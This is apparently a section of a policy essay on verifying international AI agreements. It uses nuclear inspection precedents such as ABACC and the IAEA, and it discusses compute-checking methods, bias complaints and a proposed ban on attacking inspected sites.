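Argentina and Brazil have equal power in ABACC. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), each country names two of the four members of its governing commission, and its secretariat consists of six Argentines and six Brazilians. The two top officials, one from each country, swap jobs every year. Inspectors from each country inspect the other's plants. Most of them work in the two countries' nuclear industries and go on missions when ABACC calls them. The IAEA has inspected alongside them since 1994. ABACC carried out 119 inspections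 in 2025. Nuclear Engineering International put its budget at $4 million in 2010.

*“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history based on archives and interviews, explains why both governments agreed to this. They first planned for their nuclear commissions to inspect each other's countries. Negotiators realised that any irregularity could become a quarrel between the two governments, so they created a joint organisation, ABACC, to stand between them. They also wanted a buffer between themselves and the IAEA, partly because Brazilians worried about industrial espionage. A Brazilian safeguards expert compared ABACC to cotton placed between two crystals.

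According to *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018), both governments also thought that letting other countries demand inspections, as Latin America's treaty against nuclear weapons did, was likely to cause conflict. Amendments to the treaty gave that power to the IAEA alone.

Mutual inspection weakens a selective-treatment claim because each inspecting country must accept the same treatment in return. But Brazil and Argentina had become friendlier before they agreed to mutual inspection. They settled a dispute over river dams in 1979, Brazil quietly helped Argentina during the Falklands War, and civilian presidents later toured each other's enrichment plants. Salas and Ceglia, who were the two countries' ambassadors to Turkey, warn in *Argentina and Brazil set an example for world peace* that other countries cannot automatically copy the arrangement.

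The United States and the Soviet Union were much less friendly in 1988, when they began inspecting each other's missile bases. But those inspectors mainly counted missiles, while an engineer from a rival AI company could learn valuable secrets from an ordinary visit to a data centre.

Other countries might also distrust a joint American and Chinese agency. In the 1980s some Western observers feared that Brazil and Argentina would build a bomb together. IAEA inspections help ease that concern, and an AI agency run by two rivals would need an outside inspector for the same reason.

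### Intelligence, statistics and complaints

Iran distrusts evidence that comes from Israel, and other accused states would probably distrust evidence from a rival's spies too. INSS, an Israeli research institute, notes that only the Agency could start the JCPOA's access procedure, so a rival government could pass on a tip but could not demand a visit. An AI agreement could go further and say that foreign intelligence can justify an inquiry but can never prove a violation by itself. Inspectors would need their own evidence, like the samples the Agency's inspectors took at Turquzabad.

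The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that intelligence agencies would share less if the accused state saw their evidence. Giving the state only a summary would reduce that risk but make the accusation harder to answer. The requirement for separate evidence would also let some guilty states escape, particularly in AI.

Publishing inspection figures would help settle arguments about who gets inspected most. In 2024 ABACC spent 387 inspector-days on Brazil's 25 facilities and 156 on Argentina's 50, or about 15 days per facility in Brazil and three in Argentina. ABACC's report explains that inspectors had to be present almost continuously while a Brazilian power plant moved its used fuel into storage. Without that explanation, a Brazilian official could call the difference discrimination. Outsiders cannot check Najafi's percentages in the same way.

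An AI inspectorate could publish inspector-days per unit of computing power for each country and explain any large differences. A state planning to cheat could use the figures to guess where inspectors seldom look. Publishing them after a year's delay would make them less useful to such a state.

An independent tribunal could hear complaints of bias, but its ruling might come too late. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled in 2003 that his removal was unlawful, but by then his successor had been in office for about a year.

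An accused state could file a complaint simply to gain time, so the tribunal would have to work quickly and inspections would have to continue in the meantime. A powerful member could also disable the tribunal, as the United States did to the World Trade Organization's appeals court in 2019 by blocking the appointment of judges.

### A ban on attacking inspected sites

None of these terms addresses the claim that inspections expose sites to attack, because even a fair inspectorate can draw up a list of targets. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, including after their 1999 war. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the same danger.

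A ban on attacking sites would conflict with the "protective actions" in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Members would lose what may be their quickest way to stop a dangerous project, and a state that cheats could use the ban to protect its project. Protecting a site only while inspectors have access to it would reduce that problem and give states a reason to keep letting inspectors in.

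The agreement could also set out what happens if a state breaks the ban. The attacker would lose its vote and its access to inspectors' reports. The state it attacked would have a few days to list what the site had contained, and would have to reopen the site once independent engineers judged it safe.

### Checking computation without exposing secrets

AI inspectors need a way to check what chips have done without seeing the model, the data or the code, much as the inspectors at Resende measured uranium without seeing the centrifuges. Baker and colleagues propose that states declare their large AI clusters and what they have used them for. Inspectors would then check that the declared work was genuine and within the rules, that the clusters had done nothing else, and that no large clusters were hidden. The paper describes six largely independent ways to make these checks.

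One approach relies on security features in the AI chips. A chip could sign a record showing which code and data had produced a model. Inspectors could also run tests inside a protected part of the chip, using a program both sides had examined, and see only a short result such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic, an AI company, and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

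Two others use separate devices. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The two sides could analyse sensitive records in a shared, secure computer room. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, and the inspected state would control everything that left the room.

In that room, inspectors could rerun random segments of a declared training run and see if they got roughly the same results. If 5% of the segments were false and a false segment always failed the test, inspectors who checked 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one. They would learn very little about the model. But a state might forge records that pass, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for forgeries among the unsolved problems.

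The last three are whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think these could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably get around the chip features and devices until researchers make substantial progress. Some insecure chips might also need replacing, and 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. The methods that need the least preparation are also the most open to complaints of bias, because they depend on informants and spies.

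The methods also suit much looser rules than those in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Baker and colleagues designed them for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for 60 days is 120,000 chip-days, about ten times the roughly 11,700 that H100s need to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. If power sensors missed 5% of the work in a centre with 10,000 chips, the equivalent of 500 chips could reach that limit unnoticed in about 23 days.

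*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) studied how states could verify several possible agreements. According to IAPS, it made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Those assumptions are right for this purpose, because an accused state will not give inspectors or their equipment the benefit of the doubt. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. If such tools work, a state could no longer cite secrecy to refuse all inspection. It could still say it did not trust the equipment, so it would need to help design and test the equipment before any dispute arose.

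### The claims that would survive

An agreement with all of these terms would start with every frontier state as a party, but the non-party claim could return if one withdrew. The sovereignty claim would be limited to disputes about particular secrets and devices, although any state could still leave if the agreement had a withdrawal clause like the NPT's.

A state under suspicion will always receive more attention than its neighbours, so it could still make a weaker claim of selective treatment. Published reasons and a tribunal could show that the attention was justified, but they would probably not convince the accused government.

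Treaty terms would do least to weaken the claim about attacks on inspected sites. The IAEA General Conference's resolutions against attacks on nuclear facilities did not stop the United States or Israel from bombing Iran's, and a treaty ban would also depend on the restraint of states strong enough to ignore it. If a member bombed an inspected data centre, the victim would have good reason to doubt any promise that it was safe to reopen, but no good reason to withhold a list of what the building had contained.
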